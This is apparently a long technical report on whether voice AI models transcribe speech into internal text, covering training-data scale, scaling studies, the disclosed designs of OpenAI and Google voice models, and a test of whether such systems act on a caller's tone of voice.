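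The ratio of 100 tokens to four exaggerates the difference, because it depends on how a developer encodes sound. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model that represents speech with 6.25 positions per second, fewer than two per text token. Counting words gives a fairer comparison.

### Why it might fade

With enough audio, a model might learn vocabulary, grammar and facts from sound, as children learn to talk before they can read. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that transcription errors, or the computation spent on transcribing, may help explain why speech models do worse with spoken input than with written input. A model that went straight from sound to meaning would have more layers left for answering the question, so longer training might favour it.

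A text-only stage would also lose the speaker's delivery. A model that predicts the next moment of a recording has to track voice, pace and mood, which a transcript doesn't contain. The more a developer trains a model to predict detailed audio, the more a text-only stage would hurt its predictions.

However, this argument counts only against the text-first claim, since a model could keep its internal text and also track delivery. A comparison by Manakul and colleagues suggests that training with text need not make a model worse at sound. They trained one model on audio tokens alone and another on the same kind of tokens interleaved with transcripts. The first scored 70.1% on Salmon, a test of acoustic knowledge, and the second scored 70.4%. They did not check whether either model formed text internally.

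### How much language is in 100 million hours?

Xiaomi reports training MiMo-Audio on more than 100 million hours of audio, which it calls ten times as much as any earlier open speech model. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that comes to

100,000,000 hours × 60 minutes × 150 words = 900 billion words

At roughly 1.3 tokens per English word, a full transcript of the largest open audio collection would be about 1.2 trillion tokens long. Current text models train on tens of trillions. The collection would add only 4% more language for a text model trained on 30 trillion tokens. Matching those 30 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 billion hours of speech.

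This estimate is generous to audio because it assumes that somebody is always talking and treats a word of small talk as equal to a word from a textbook. But it counts only words, and a model can also learn things from audio that it can't learn from text, such as what sarcasm sounds like.

Xiaomi's figure of 100 million hours is consistent with the rest of its report. The second phase of training used 2.4 trillion audio tokens, which is about 107 million hours at 6.25 tokens per second.

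Other open models were trained on much less audio. According to *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark paper, Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Audio on over 13 million hours of audio and text. In *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), iFlytek also reports using 13 million hours of audio for its newer model. At the same speaking rate, 13 million hours contain about 117 billion words, or half a per cent of the 30 trillion tokens.

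### What else do these models learn from?

Alibaba counts its training data in tokens instead of hours. The table compares MiMo-Audio with two of Alibaba's models, using figures from *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026). The text column covers only the text that developers mixed in with the audio, not the text used to train the starting model.

| Model | Audio tokens | Text tokens alongside | Starting weights |
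|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.77 trillion | 0.57 trillion | Qwen3 |
| MiMo-Audio, first phase | 1.4 trillion | 1.2 trillion | MiMo-7B-Base |
| MiMo-Audio, second phase | 2.4 trillion | 2.6 trillion | First-phase model |
| Qwen3.8-Omni | 0.7 trillion | 1.1 trillion | Qwen3.8-Next |

All three models started from the weights of a language model already trained on text. The amount of audio grew quickly at first, from 0.3 trillion tokens in *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) to 0.77 trillion in Qwen3-Omni six months later. But token counts don't show how many hours of audio were used, because one token covers about 40 milliseconds in Qwen2-Audio and 160 in Qwen3.8-Omni. If every audio token in Qwen3.8-Omni's main training phase covered 160 milliseconds, the total would be about 31 million hours.

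Alibaba's training procedure also fits speech to an existing text model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a first stage in which the developers keep the language model's weights fixed and train the audio encoder on pairs of audio and text. They used the same approach for the previous and next generations. For Qwen3.8-Omni, they trained the encoder before this stage to reproduce transcripts from a speech recogniser. The encoder learns to produce vectors that suit a text model before the language model's weights can change.

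Xiaomi's developers went further in tying audio to text. They ran speech recognition on the recordings and included transcription among the training tasks. In the first phase, they scored the model only on its text predictions, so it processed 1.4 trillion tokens of speech without having to predict audio. In the second phase, it also had to predict audio, but text tokens had a weight of 100 in the training score, while each of the eight kinds of audio token had a weight of 12 or less. When producing speech, the model alternates between five text tokens and five stretches of audio, so it writes words slightly before it speaks them.

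MiMo-Audio's additional audio came with more training in turning speech into text, so finding a clear transcript in its middle layers would not show that such a transcript forms without being taught. Finding none would be more surprising, and much stronger evidence that scale removes the text stage.

#### Did the extra audio change how the model understands speech?

Xiaomi tested this with SpeechMMLU, a spoken version of the MMLU exam, giving the models the same questions in writing and in speech. The table shows accuracy in per cent for MiMo-Audio and Kimi-Audio before any instruction training.

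| Question → answer | MiMo-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Text → text | 72.5 | 70.7 |
| Speech → text | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| Speech → speech | 69.1 | 11.8 |

When both models answer in text, switching from written to spoken questions lowers MiMo-Audio's score by 3.0 points and Kimi-Audio's by 2.8. On this test, training on roughly eight times as much audio gave MiMo-Audio no visible advantage in recalling facts when the question was spoken. Xiaomi emphasises the difference between the first and last rows, which is 3.4 points for MiMo-Audio and 58.9 for Kimi-Audio, but nearly all of Kimi-Audio's loss comes from having to speak the answer.

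The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. It does show that a small performance gap between spoken and written questions is weak evidence about whether a model uses a text stage. A model could have a small gap either because it transcribes accurately or because it has learned to reason directly from sound.

### How does learning from speech scale?

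Researchers have also measured how quickly speech models improve with more training. These studies show how much training a model would need to learn language without internal text, though none of them looked for such text.

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, trained more than 50 models on speech alone, with up to 823 million parameters, and compared them with text models from the Pythia family. Before scores started to level off, they followed a power law

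Q ∝ C^γ

where Q is the score, C is the computation used in training and γ measures how fast the score rises. Suppose a text model gets ten times as much computation. To improve by the same proportion, a speech model needs its computation multiplied by 10 raised to the power γ(text)/γ(speech), which the last column gives.

| Task | γ, text | γ, speech | Increase needed for speech |
|---|---|---|---|
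| Prefer the grammatical sentence | 0.066 | 0.021 | about 1,400-fold |
| Prefer a story ending that stays on topic | 0.039 | 0.025 | about 36-fold |
| Prefer the ending that makes sense | 0.046 | 0.017 | about 500-fold |

These figures are the basis for the paper's claim that speech models improve "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly". Cuervo and Marxer conclude that a speech-only model could eventually match text models, but at a cost that might be prohibitive. They consider their extrapolation optimistic, partly because improvement slows as scores approach their maximum. The models were small by current standards, though, and the phonetic units they used may not be the best way to learn from sound.

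Speech models need much less audio training when they also learn from text. Maimon and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter text model and trained it on 15 billion tokens of speech, text and interleaved data. The resulting model scored 88.3% on the story-topic test, compared with 78.0% for Cuervo and Marxer's best speech-only model, which was trained on 82 billion tokens. The text-based model was also much larger, so text alone does not explain the difference.

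The two studies also differ on how best to use a larger compute budget. For 2 × 10²⁰ operations, the speech-only results point to a model of 463 million parameters trained on 72 billion tokens. Maimon and colleagues got their best result at that budget from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 4.2 billion tokens. A developer who starts from a text model may therefore gain more by choosing a larger one than by collecting more speech. This is a practical reason to expect text to remain part of voice models, whatever would happen with unlimited audio.

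#### Starting from random weights with mostly audio

Manakul and colleagues trained a family of models called SODA from random weights on audio and text together. First they trained 64 smaller models to find the best balance between the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D for a given amount of computation C:

N ∝ C^0.367 and D ∝ C^0.579

With ten times the computation, a developer should use about 2.3 times as many parameters and 3.8 times as many tokens. For text models, an earlier study recommended increasing both equally. Manakul and colleagues suggest that audio models need more data because each audio token carries less information.

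They then trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, 95% of them from speech recordings with transcripts and 5% from ordinary web text. Most of the distinct language still came from the web text. The speech came from about 305,000 hours of recordings, which at four text tokens per second contain about 4.4 billion tokens' worth of words, while the web text came to about 25 billion tokens.

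The largest SODA model chose the grammatical sentence 71.3% of the time in writing but only 52.4% in speech, where guessing would score 50%. Part of the difficulty comes from the acoustic detail in the audio tokens. In a smaller experiment, a model that received only the part of each token that tracks the words scored 58.6% on spoken grammar, while one that also received the acoustic detail scored 50.9%.

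To see what a text model contributes, the researchers trained a second 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same data but started it from Qwen3. The table shows both models' scores in per cent.

| Measure | Random start | Text start |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong when transcribing speech | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Choosing a sensible written continuation, early in training | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| The same test at the end | 44.5 | 47.1 |
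| Telling real written words from invented ones, at the end | 74.7 | 79.2 |

Starting from a text model helped with written knowledge. The model that started from random weights never caught up, though it closed most of the gap on the continuation test. Manakul and colleagues conclude that training mostly on audio cannot fully recover what a text model already knows. But text made up only a small share of their training data, and a model trained on a larger share might have caught up.

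The random-start model was better at transcription, which matters more for the text stage. Sternberg and colleagues found almost no readable text in a model they trained from random weights. SODA shows that longer training from random weights can produce a model that transcribes speech well, at least when asked. SODA's training sequences often place a transcript straight after the recording, which teaches transcription directly. The text-start model may also have done badly for unrelated reasons, since its training was unstable and its error rate sometimes jumped.

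### Has anyone looked inside such a model?

No one appears to have published a readout of internal text for MiMo-Audio, which trained on the most audio, or for SODA, which trained on speech and text together from random weights. The nearest evidence comes from Qwen3-Omni, where words were still readable in the middle layers, including "water" and "gate" in the Nixon clip, after training on 0.77 trillion tokens of audio. So a large amount of audio does not always remove readable words. But the Qwen3-Omni study did not count how many spoken words could be recovered, and no version of the model trained on less audio exists for comparison.

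The weights of MiMo-Audio and SODA are public, so researchers could apply the logit lens, the latent lens and probes to them now. Comparing the random-start and text-start versions of SODA would be especially useful, because they were trained on the same data for the same length of time. The comparison would show whether internal text still depends on text initialisation after 500 billion tokens.

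Testing the effect of scale would require new training runs. A researcher could keep the amount of text fixed, add increasing amounts of audio, and examine the model at each step with both probes and the logit lens. The extra audio should come without transcripts, because transcripts would also give the model more practice at transcription. Erasing the word information at each step would show whether the model came to need it less.

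Training on far more audio might remove the text stage for some questions but not others. People often talk about the weather and football, so a model could learn about them from sound, but they rarely discuss the melting point of tungsten. If scarce audio causes the text stage, internal text should fade first for commonly discussed subjects and last for facts that appear almost entirely in writing.

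### A model with no text at all

The Tribune's *Jack Dorseys Block launches Dessa* quotes Block as saying that it trained Dessa, a full-duplex model like PersonaPlex, on "nothing but human conversation", with "No text, no pretrained models". If this description is accurate, Dessa is native in the strictest sense, because its training included no text.

It is not the first model to learn from speech alone, as GSLM and the models of Cuervo and Marxer did so too. Standard Intelligence's *hertz dev* describes an open audio-only model with 8.5 billion parameters. The company tried starting it both with and without a text model's weights and found that it learned language either way, though the announcement gives no scores. Block makes a narrower claim on its website, quoted by The Indian Express, that Dessa is, as far as the company knows, the first speech-only model able to hold a realistic live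 conversation.

The published demonstrations support some of this. NDTV Profit's *Jack Dorsey's Block Unveils Dessa AI Model That Laughs* reports Block's claim that nobody steered the model during the recordings. Dessa laughs before the other person has finished speaking and talks about Christopher Nolan's films. It also goes off on an odd tangent about Superman films and mistakes its partner for someone called Ronaldo. The clips show that Dessa can converse, but not how much it knows, and companies choose their own demonstrations.

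Dessa also does not show what happens when a developer adds far more audio. Block says the model learned from "hundreds of times fewer words" than a text model does. If that means 300 times fewer than a 30-trillion-token model, Dessa was trained on about 77 billion words, or 8.5 million hours of audio, less than a tenth of MiMo-Audio's total. This estimate is rough because Block did not say which text model it meant. Whatever the true number, Dessa lacks internal text because it was trained without text, not because so much audio made text unnecessary. A model trained on both audio and text might still use text internally.

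#### What could researchers measure instead?

The logit lens couldn't produce text from Dessa, because Dessa's output is sound. It could at most show which sounds score highest at a middle layer. That might still be informative. For example, if someone said "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the sounds of "London" might appear in the middle layers before Dessa spoke.

Researchers could also look for words in Dessa's hidden states without assuming they take written form. They would transcribe the recordings with a separate recogniser and train a probe to identify the current word from the hidden states. A successful probe would show that the model distinguishes words, but not that it transcribes the speech internally, because the researchers would supply the labels. To check that the probe finds more than raw sound, they could compare "doctor" in several voices with a similar-sounding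 word such as "docker". If the hidden states for "doctor" are close to each other across voices and far from those for "docker", Dessa has something like a concept of the word. If they are also close to those for "physician", it represents some of the meaning.

Another method compares Dessa with a text model without requiring a shared vocabulary. Dessa listens to a set of sentences and the text model reads them. Let hᵢ be Dessa's average hidden state for sentence i, and tᵢ the text model's. The researcher measures how similar each pair of sentences is inside each model and correlates the results over all pairs:

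r = correlation of sim(hᵢ, hⱼ) with sim(tᵢ, tⱼ)

A high r would mean the two models organise the sentences in similar ways. Sentences that share words would have similar representations in both models, so the test should include paraphrases with different wording. If r stayed high, a model could learn much the same concepts as a text model without training on text. Similar concepts in other voice models would then be weaker evidence that those models get them from a transcript.

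All of these tests require Dessa's hidden states. The Indian Express reports that Block has released no weights, parameter count or evaluation results, and that the model is available only as a preview behind a waiting list. The launch coverage also doesn't say how many hours of audio Block trained on or how Dessa converts sound into tokens. The conversion method affects the claim about text, because a developer can train an audio encoder on transcripts, as Alibaba did, even if the language model never sees any. Block says it used no pretrained models, which would rule out an existing encoder trained this way, but only a technical report could confirm how Block built its own.

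Block has promised a small group of AI safety researchers early access to its model, but talking to the model will not be enough to show whether it has a text stage. Until someone outside the company can examine the model's hidden states, hertz-dev is more useful to study because its developers have released it openly.

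## What is known about how closed voice models are built?

OpenAI's and Google's disclosures show that their voice models take in sound directly and also learned from text. Block claims to have trained its voice model Dessa without text, but neither OpenAI nor Google makes that claim about its own models. The two companies have disclosed little about the choices that mattered most in the open models, such as whether audio training started from a text model's weights. In OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, the voice model hands difficult requests to a second model that works from text, so the system uses text for those requests whether or not the voice model transcribes speech internally.

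### GPT-4o and the claim of a single network

ChatGPT's first voice mode was a cascade built around GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Users waited 2.8 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, which was trained "end-to-end across text, vision, and audio" and uses one neural network to process all inputs and outputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model took 0.32 seconds on average to respond to speech.

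GPT-4o is therefore native in sense 1 (no separate recogniser at the interface) and, according to OpenAI, in sense 2 (one network trained end to end). Its speed is not evidence against latent transcription, because a latent transcript forms in the hidden states while the network processes the sound and so adds no waiting time. A cascade does add a wait, because the recogniser has to write its transcript before the next model can start.

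OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o's text and voice capabilities on data that included web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio and video. The web text rules out sense 5 (no text in training). The system card does not specify how much audio OpenAI used, or whether training included audio from the first step (sense 3) or started from a text model's weights (sense 4). OpenAI writes that the multimodal data served "to teach the LLMs how to interpret and generate non-textual input and output". This could mean that OpenAI trained a language model first and added audio later, but it would also fit joint training.

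According to the safety sections of the system card, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice in rare cases during testing. The old cascade could not have done this, because its text model and synthesiser never received the user's voice. GPT-4o must therefore pass some information about the voice from input to output, beyond any text. It could still form a transcript along the way. TGSLM, for example, writes each word before speaking it and still carries emotion over from the prompt.

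OpenAI also found that training GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests in text largely carried over to speech. When it converted its written safety tests to audio, 93% of replies had no unsafe content, compared with 95% for text. The result is consistent with written and spoken requests reaching shared representations, as they seem to in the open models. But it is weak evidence of an internal transcript, because those representations could encode concepts rather than words, and because OpenAI also used audio in later training.

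That later training makes GPT-4o harder to study from outside. OpenAI trained the model on a diverse set of voices so that it would behave the same way whoever was speaking, and taught it to refuse to identify people by their voices. If GPT-4o ignores something about a voice, it may have learned to do so while still keeping the information in its hidden states.

### GPT-Realtime-2 and GPT-Live-1

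OpenAI has disclosed less about its newer voice models. Its announcement *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces GPT-Realtime-2 as a voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". That phrase describes how well the model reasons and leaves open whether it started from GPT-5's weights. The announcement does not cover architecture or training data.

OpenAI's pricing is compatible with GPT-Realtime-2 reading either discrete speech units or continuous vectors. OpenAI charges $32 per million "audio tokens" of input, and a "token" can be a discrete unit or, as developers of adapter-based models also use the word, one position in a sequence of continuous vectors.

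Developers can set GPT-Realtime-2's reasoning effort to one of five levels. In OpenAI's text models, this setting controls how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers. If GPT-Realtime-2 works the same way, it does some of its reasoning in text after receiving the question. This text stage would differ from latent transcription, and it could exist even if the model processed the speech without forming a transcript.

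GPT-Live-1 replaced the older voice mode as ChatGPT's default in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes it as a full-duplex model that decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. OpenAI said when it offered the model to developers in September that a single model handles both listening and speaking, which makes GPT-Live-1 native in sense 1.

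OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) does not settle whether the other senses apply. It describes the training data in general terms, as information from the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers. It does not mention an audio encoder, the amount of audio or the starting weights. Sense 5 does not apply, because OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *GPT-Live 1*, lists text as both an input and an output.

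According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Managing GPT-Live sessions*, the voice model's context window holds 128,000 tokens, including written instructions, conversation text and audio tokens. When the window is more than 90% full, the service starts a replacement copy of the model. The replacement receives the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history, made up of recent messages and, when available, a summary of older ones.

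OpenAI does not specify whether this history contains any audio. It is probably text, because the history that developers can supply at the start of a session has to be text and has the same limit of 8,192 tokens. If so, late in a long conversation GPT-Live-1 has only text from the beginning. It would have lost the user's tone of voice from that part, even if it detected the tone at the time.

### What does GPT-Live-1 pass on when it delegates?

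When a question needs a web search or deeper reasoning, GPT-Live-1 passes the work to another model (the backend) and keeps talking in the meantime. In ChatGPT, the backend at launch was GPT-5.5. Developers who use the API can choose a different one, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes as "a backend text model like GPT‑6 Astra or a third-party model".

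The form of the request is easiest to establish when developers run the backend themselves. GPT-Live-1 then sends their software a notice that it wants help. As OpenAI explains in its guide to delegation, the notice contains an identifier and a time, but neither the user's words nor a description of the task. The software has to work out the request from the transcript and its own records. Pipecat, a toolkit for building voice agents, does this by sending the backend everything in the transcript since the previous delegation. The whole process looks like this:

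speech → GPT-Live-1 signals for help → transcript goes to the backend → backend returns text → GPT-Live-1 speaks the result

Each piece of returned text can be up to 500 tokens long. The developer marks it either as something to say aloud, which GPT-Live-1 may paraphrase, or as background for later replies.

Developers can also let OpenAI run the backend. OpenAI's service then supplies "relevant conversation context". OpenAI has not published a description of this context's format, but it is very likely text, because OpenAI calls the backend a text model. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* also warns that delegation "does not automatically send audio to your backend".

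The best account of ChatGPT's voice system is *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026). When a voice session starts, a server opens a session with the backend model and loads the initial conversation into it, so that the model is ready before the first request. The server also uses partial transcripts and timing to divide the continuous, sometimes overlapping speech into separate messages. The chat window, analytics and parts of the safety infrastructure use these messages. The backend model probably receives them too, though Uberti and Malkani do not state this directly.

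When GPT-Live-1 delegates a question, the backend that does the hard reasoning works much like the text model in a cascade. The text-first claim is therefore true of the backend by design, whatever happens inside the voice model. If a caller heard a long list of fees and said "Great, book it" sarcastically, the backend would read an instruction to book unless GPT-Live-1 or the developer's software passed on the sarcasm.

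OpenAI's advice to developers confirms that the backend does not normally receive the call's audio. For tasks that depend on the sound itself, such as detecting an answering machine's beep, OpenAI suggests sending a copy of the call to a separate model that can process audio.

GPT-Live-1 still chooses when to delegate and how to phrase the result, and it could use the speaker's tone for both. Because the backend depends on the transcript, it could misread a sentence that GPT-Live-1 understood correctly. OpenAI warns in its sample instructions for backends that transcripts "can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases, and later corrections".

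Delegation also limits what outsiders can learn from GPT-Live-1's answers. A good answer to a difficult spoken question may come from GPT-5.5 processing a transcript and reveal little about the voice model. OpenAI ran the safety evaluations in the system card with delegation on, so those results describe the combination of models.

### How does sound get into Gemini?

Google has explained what it means by "native" more clearly than OpenAI has. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first generation of Gemini models, calls them "natively multimodal" because Google trained them jointly on text, images, audio and video, which is sense 3 of "native". The report doesn't give the share of audio in the training data, and Google changed the data mixture during training, so audio may have played a small part in some phases.

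The same report has the best evidence that a closed model was not initialised from a text model. The team describes Gemini as "multimodal from the beginning", in contrast to earlier systems including DeepMind's Flamingo, which added vision to a language model already trained on text. The contrast suggests that Gemini did not start that way, but the passage is about images and does not specify Gemini's starting weights.

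#### A native model with a speech encoder

The first Gemini received audio not as raw sound but as features from the Universal Speech Model (USM), which Google developed for speech recognition. The team said it did this to capture nuances that a transcript would lose. So a model that Google calls native can still have a speech encoder in front of it, much like Ultravox or Qwen2-Audio. Unlike the developers of those models, Google trained the language model on several kinds of data together instead of attaching the encoder to a finished text model.

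Whether the first Gemini was native in sense 2 depends on whether Google kept adjusting USM's weights while it trained the rest. The architecture section does not cover this or specify which version of USM supplied the features. A version trained on transcripts might largely tell words apart before the language model received any input, as the encoder in Qwen2-Audio does.

The report describes Gemini's inputs as "interleaved", but this may not mean switching between speech and text within sentences, which produced readable text in the Llama speech model. Google's term would also cover a web page with a recording between two paragraphs, which would do much less to train a model to connect each spoken word with its written form.

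#### What changed in Gemini 2.5?

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team trained the model to produce speech as well as understand it, and increased the pretraining data, which covers more than 200 languages. They also introduced "causal audio representations", in which each moment depends only on the sound up to that point, so the model can start processing a sentence before the speaker has finished it.

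The report's account of the architecture mentions neither USM nor any other audio encoder. Google may have adapted USM to work causally or replaced it. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as having "a native multimodal encoder trained end-to-end", but Google's own architecture section does not include this description.

The same paper has firmer information about Gemma 3n, a smaller model whose weights Google has released. Gemma 3n's audio encoder has 680 million parameters and uses the USM architecture, so Google kept using this kind of encoder in at least one model after the first Gemini. Researchers can look for latent transcription in Gemma 3n, which they cannot do in Gemini, but the two models may differ in many ways.

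Google trained Gemini 2.5 Flash partly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match a larger one's next-token predictions. To save storage, the team kept the larger model's probabilities for only a limited number of tokens at each position. Ultravox similarly learned to match a text model that read the transcript. Google has not described how it handled audio in this step. If Gemini's larger model received the same recording as the smaller one, distillation would not by itself push the smaller model towards a transcript.

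#### The Live models

Google based its later voice models on a general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) states this in a March model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a conversational model. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) gave the same basis for its Gemini 3.5 models for live translation and transcription. This shows that Gemini 3 Pro is a good starting point for learning to transcribe, but not that it transcribes without being asked to.

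Gemini 3 Pro already accepted audio, so building a voice model on it is not strictly text initialisation, but it could have a similar effect if most of Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge came from text. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) reports that Google has not disclosed Gemini 3's training data or the details of its audio encoder. It also quotes Google's statement that Gemini 3 Pro models "aren't designed around prioritizing audio understanding".

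Gemini 4 Live, the most recent model, starts speaking after 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. Developers can raise its "thinking level" for harder tasks. As with GPT-Realtime-2, this setting may mean that the model writes text for itself before answering. The announcement does not cover how sound enters the model or what Google trained it on.

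Gemini 4 Live can also call tools while the conversation continues, and in Google's coding product Antigravity, users can talk to it while agents carry out tasks in the background. This resembles GPT-Live-1's delegation, but Google does not describe what the agents receive from the voice model. If they receive written instructions, they work from text, as GPT-Live-1's backend does.

### Where do the transcripts in the API come from?

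Developers who use a closed voice model usually see a running transcript of the conversation, but it doesn't necessarily show how the model interpreted the audio. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a separate recogniser transcribes the user's speech. The developer chooses the recogniser and can give some recognisers a prompt, such as a list of expected keywords. Changing these settings can change the transcript without changing the voice model.

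The timing also shows that the voice model does not depend on this transcript to reply. OpenAI notes that transcription runs alongside the response and may finish after it.

OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), a guide for developers, gives an example in which the speech recogniser and the voice model disagree. The recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", while the voice model replied, "Got it, you had an auto accident". The reply shows that the model understood the caller, but it could have gone from the sound to the idea of a car accident without holding the correct words as text. A perfect transcript would be no better evidence of the model's internal state, because the recogniser would have written the same words with the voice model switched off.

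The guide recommends asking the voice model itself for a transcript. The developer sends it a second request, outside the conversation, telling it to write down exactly what the user said, and the model processes the audio again. In OpenAI's examples, this costs 3 to 5 times as much as the separate recogniser when the request includes only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it includes the whole session as context.

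This method tests the right model, but it shows only that the model can transcribe on request, not whether it does latent transcription without being asked. The second attempt may also be better than whatever the model had in its hidden states when it first replied, because the model is following instructions to concentrate on the exact words.

#### Is GPT-Live-1 different?

OpenAI states in its September announcement that GPT-Live-1 "natively provides ASR transcripts and response text" (ASR is automatic speech recognition). The warning about a separate recogniser is in the Realtime API documentation and may not apply to GPT-Live-1.

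OpenAI's sentence has two plausible readings. GPT-Live-1 may itself write down the user's words as it listens. OpenAI would then have trained it to transcribe, and text would be an explicit part of its processing, much as in the version of TGSLM that writes out the spoken prompt. Alternatively, OpenAI may have built a separate recogniser into the service so that developers using it no longer have to choose one. The transcript would then be no more informative about the voice model than it is in the Realtime API.

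The "response text" is also ambiguous. If GPT-Live-1 writes its words before or while it speaks them, as MiMo-Audio does, the text is part of how it produces speech. If another component transcribes the finished audio, the text is only a record of the speech. OpenAI could resolve both questions without releasing any weights by stating which network produces each transcript.

### What have the vendors disclosed?

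In the open models that Sternberg and colleagues trained, readable text appeared clearly only when a model was both initialised from a text model and trained on interleaved speech and text. No vendor in the table has disclosed enough to show whether its models had both. Google says it trained the first Gemini jointly from the start. That does not rule out latent transcription, because Spirit LM learned to connect speech with text from random weights when it had enough interleaved data.

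"Not disclosed" in the table means the vendor's technical report or system card does not provide that information. For models known mainly from a launch announcement, the table describes only what the announcement covers.

| System | Stated design | Audio in pretraining | Text initialisation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | One network trained end to end on text, vision and audio | Yes; amount and starting point not disclosed | Not disclosed | None described |
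| GPT-Realtime-2 (May 2026) | Takes audio directly; adjustable reasoning | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Calls tools itself |
| GPT-Live-1 (July 2026) | One full-duplex model for listening and speaking | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | To a separate text model, usually through a transcript |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Speech encoder features feeding a jointly trained transformer | Yes, jointly with text; amount not disclosed | Not disclosed; "multimodal from the beginning" suggests none | None described |
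| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | Mixture-of-experts transformer with causal audio representations | Yes; amount not disclosed | Not disclosed | Calls tools itself |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (March 2026) | Based on Gemini 3 Pro | Depends on Gemini 3 Pro | Depends on Gemini 3 Pro | None described |
| Gemini 4 Live (2026) | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Calls tools in parallel; works alongside agents in Antigravity |

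## Do closed voice models act on more than the words?

When asked directly, closed voice models can often tell that a caller is crying or frightened, but in most tests they still choose the action that the words alone suggest. Some systems do change their decisions with the caller's voice, especially when their instructions specify how to respond to it. The most useful tests keep the words the same and change only the sound, so any consistent difference in the response must come from the sound.

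### Three calls in which the voice should change the outcome

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four production systems through their public APIs. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash), one from OpenAI (GPT-Realtime-2) and one from Google (Gemini 3.1 Flash Live). Each system played someone making a decision during a phone call. As a 911 dispatcher, it returned a call that had just been cut off, and the caller said that the first call was an accident and everything was fine. As a bank officer, it asked a customer to confirm a transfer of $8,400. As a recruiter, it looked for volunteers for a food drive.

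A speech synthesiser read the caller's opening words in two ways, one emotional and one calm or sincere. GPT-5.5 then wrote the caller's later replies without naming the emotion, and the synthesiser spoke them in the same tone as the opening. Each system had five calls per delivery, so each cell in the table covers 20 runs.

| Call | Emotional delivery | Appropriate response | Response to the emotional delivery | Response to the calm or sincere one |
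|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency callback | Crying | Send someone to check | Ended the call in 20 of 20 | Ended the call in 20 of 20 |
| Bank transfer | Frightened | Escalate to other staff | Approved it in 19 of 20 | Approved it in 20 of 20 |
| Volunteering | Sarcastic | Do not enrol the caller | Enrolled in 20 of 20 | Enrolled in 20 of 20 |

The single exception came from GPT-Realtime-2, which did not approve one of the frightened caller's five transfers.

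Most of the systems could detect the emotion. In a separate test, Bartelds and colleagues played only the opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, 20 times for each recording. GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus reliably answered yes for the emotional version and did so less often for the other version, with Qwen3.5 Omni Plus making no mistakes. A text model given the same words answered yes in none of 20 runs for distress and fear and in five for sarcasm, so the words alone were not enough to identify the emotion.

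Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was much worse at judging tone. It judged the calm bank customer to be frightened every time, and it called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 runs but the sarcastic one in only four. It still made the same decisions in the calls as the other systems, so the separate question was needed to tell whether a system had recognised the tone.

The question makes detection easier than it would be in a real call, because it names the emotion to listen for. The instructions for two of the scenarios may also have encouraged the systems to finish quickly, since they described the emergency callback as short and routine and told the bank officer to be concise. But the recruiter's instructions told the system to listen for whether a caller who agreed was actually willing, and every system still enrolled the sarcastic caller.

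The study is small. Each scenario used the same opening recordings in every run, so five runs show that a system behaves consistently with that caller, but not that it would behave the same way with others. Five human listeners heard the emotions in all 15 judgements of the emotional recordings, but also in four of 15 judgements of the neutral ones. The listeners did not decide how to respond to the calls. The appropriate responses come from emergency-call standards and financial guidance, and it is unclear how often trained staff would follow those standards and guidance if they heard these recordings.

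#### Do instructions help?

Bartelds and colleagues repeated the calls with two stronger sets of instructions. In the first, they told the system to pay close attention to how the caller sounded. In the second, they also added a rule, for example that the bank officer must not approve a transfer on the caller's words alone if their tone suggested pressure.

The rule made a large difference at the bank. The systems escalated the frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 runs and approved the calm caller's transfer in 16 of 20. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live escalated every frightened call. Both callers opened with the same words, so this is good evidence that the caller's voice affected the decision. Some systems also gave the voice as their reason. For example, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus mentioned "signs of pressure in your voice".

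Telling the systems only to pay attention had much less effect. GPT-Realtime-2 escalated three of five frightened calls but also three of five calm ones, so it had become more cautious without distinguishing between the voices.

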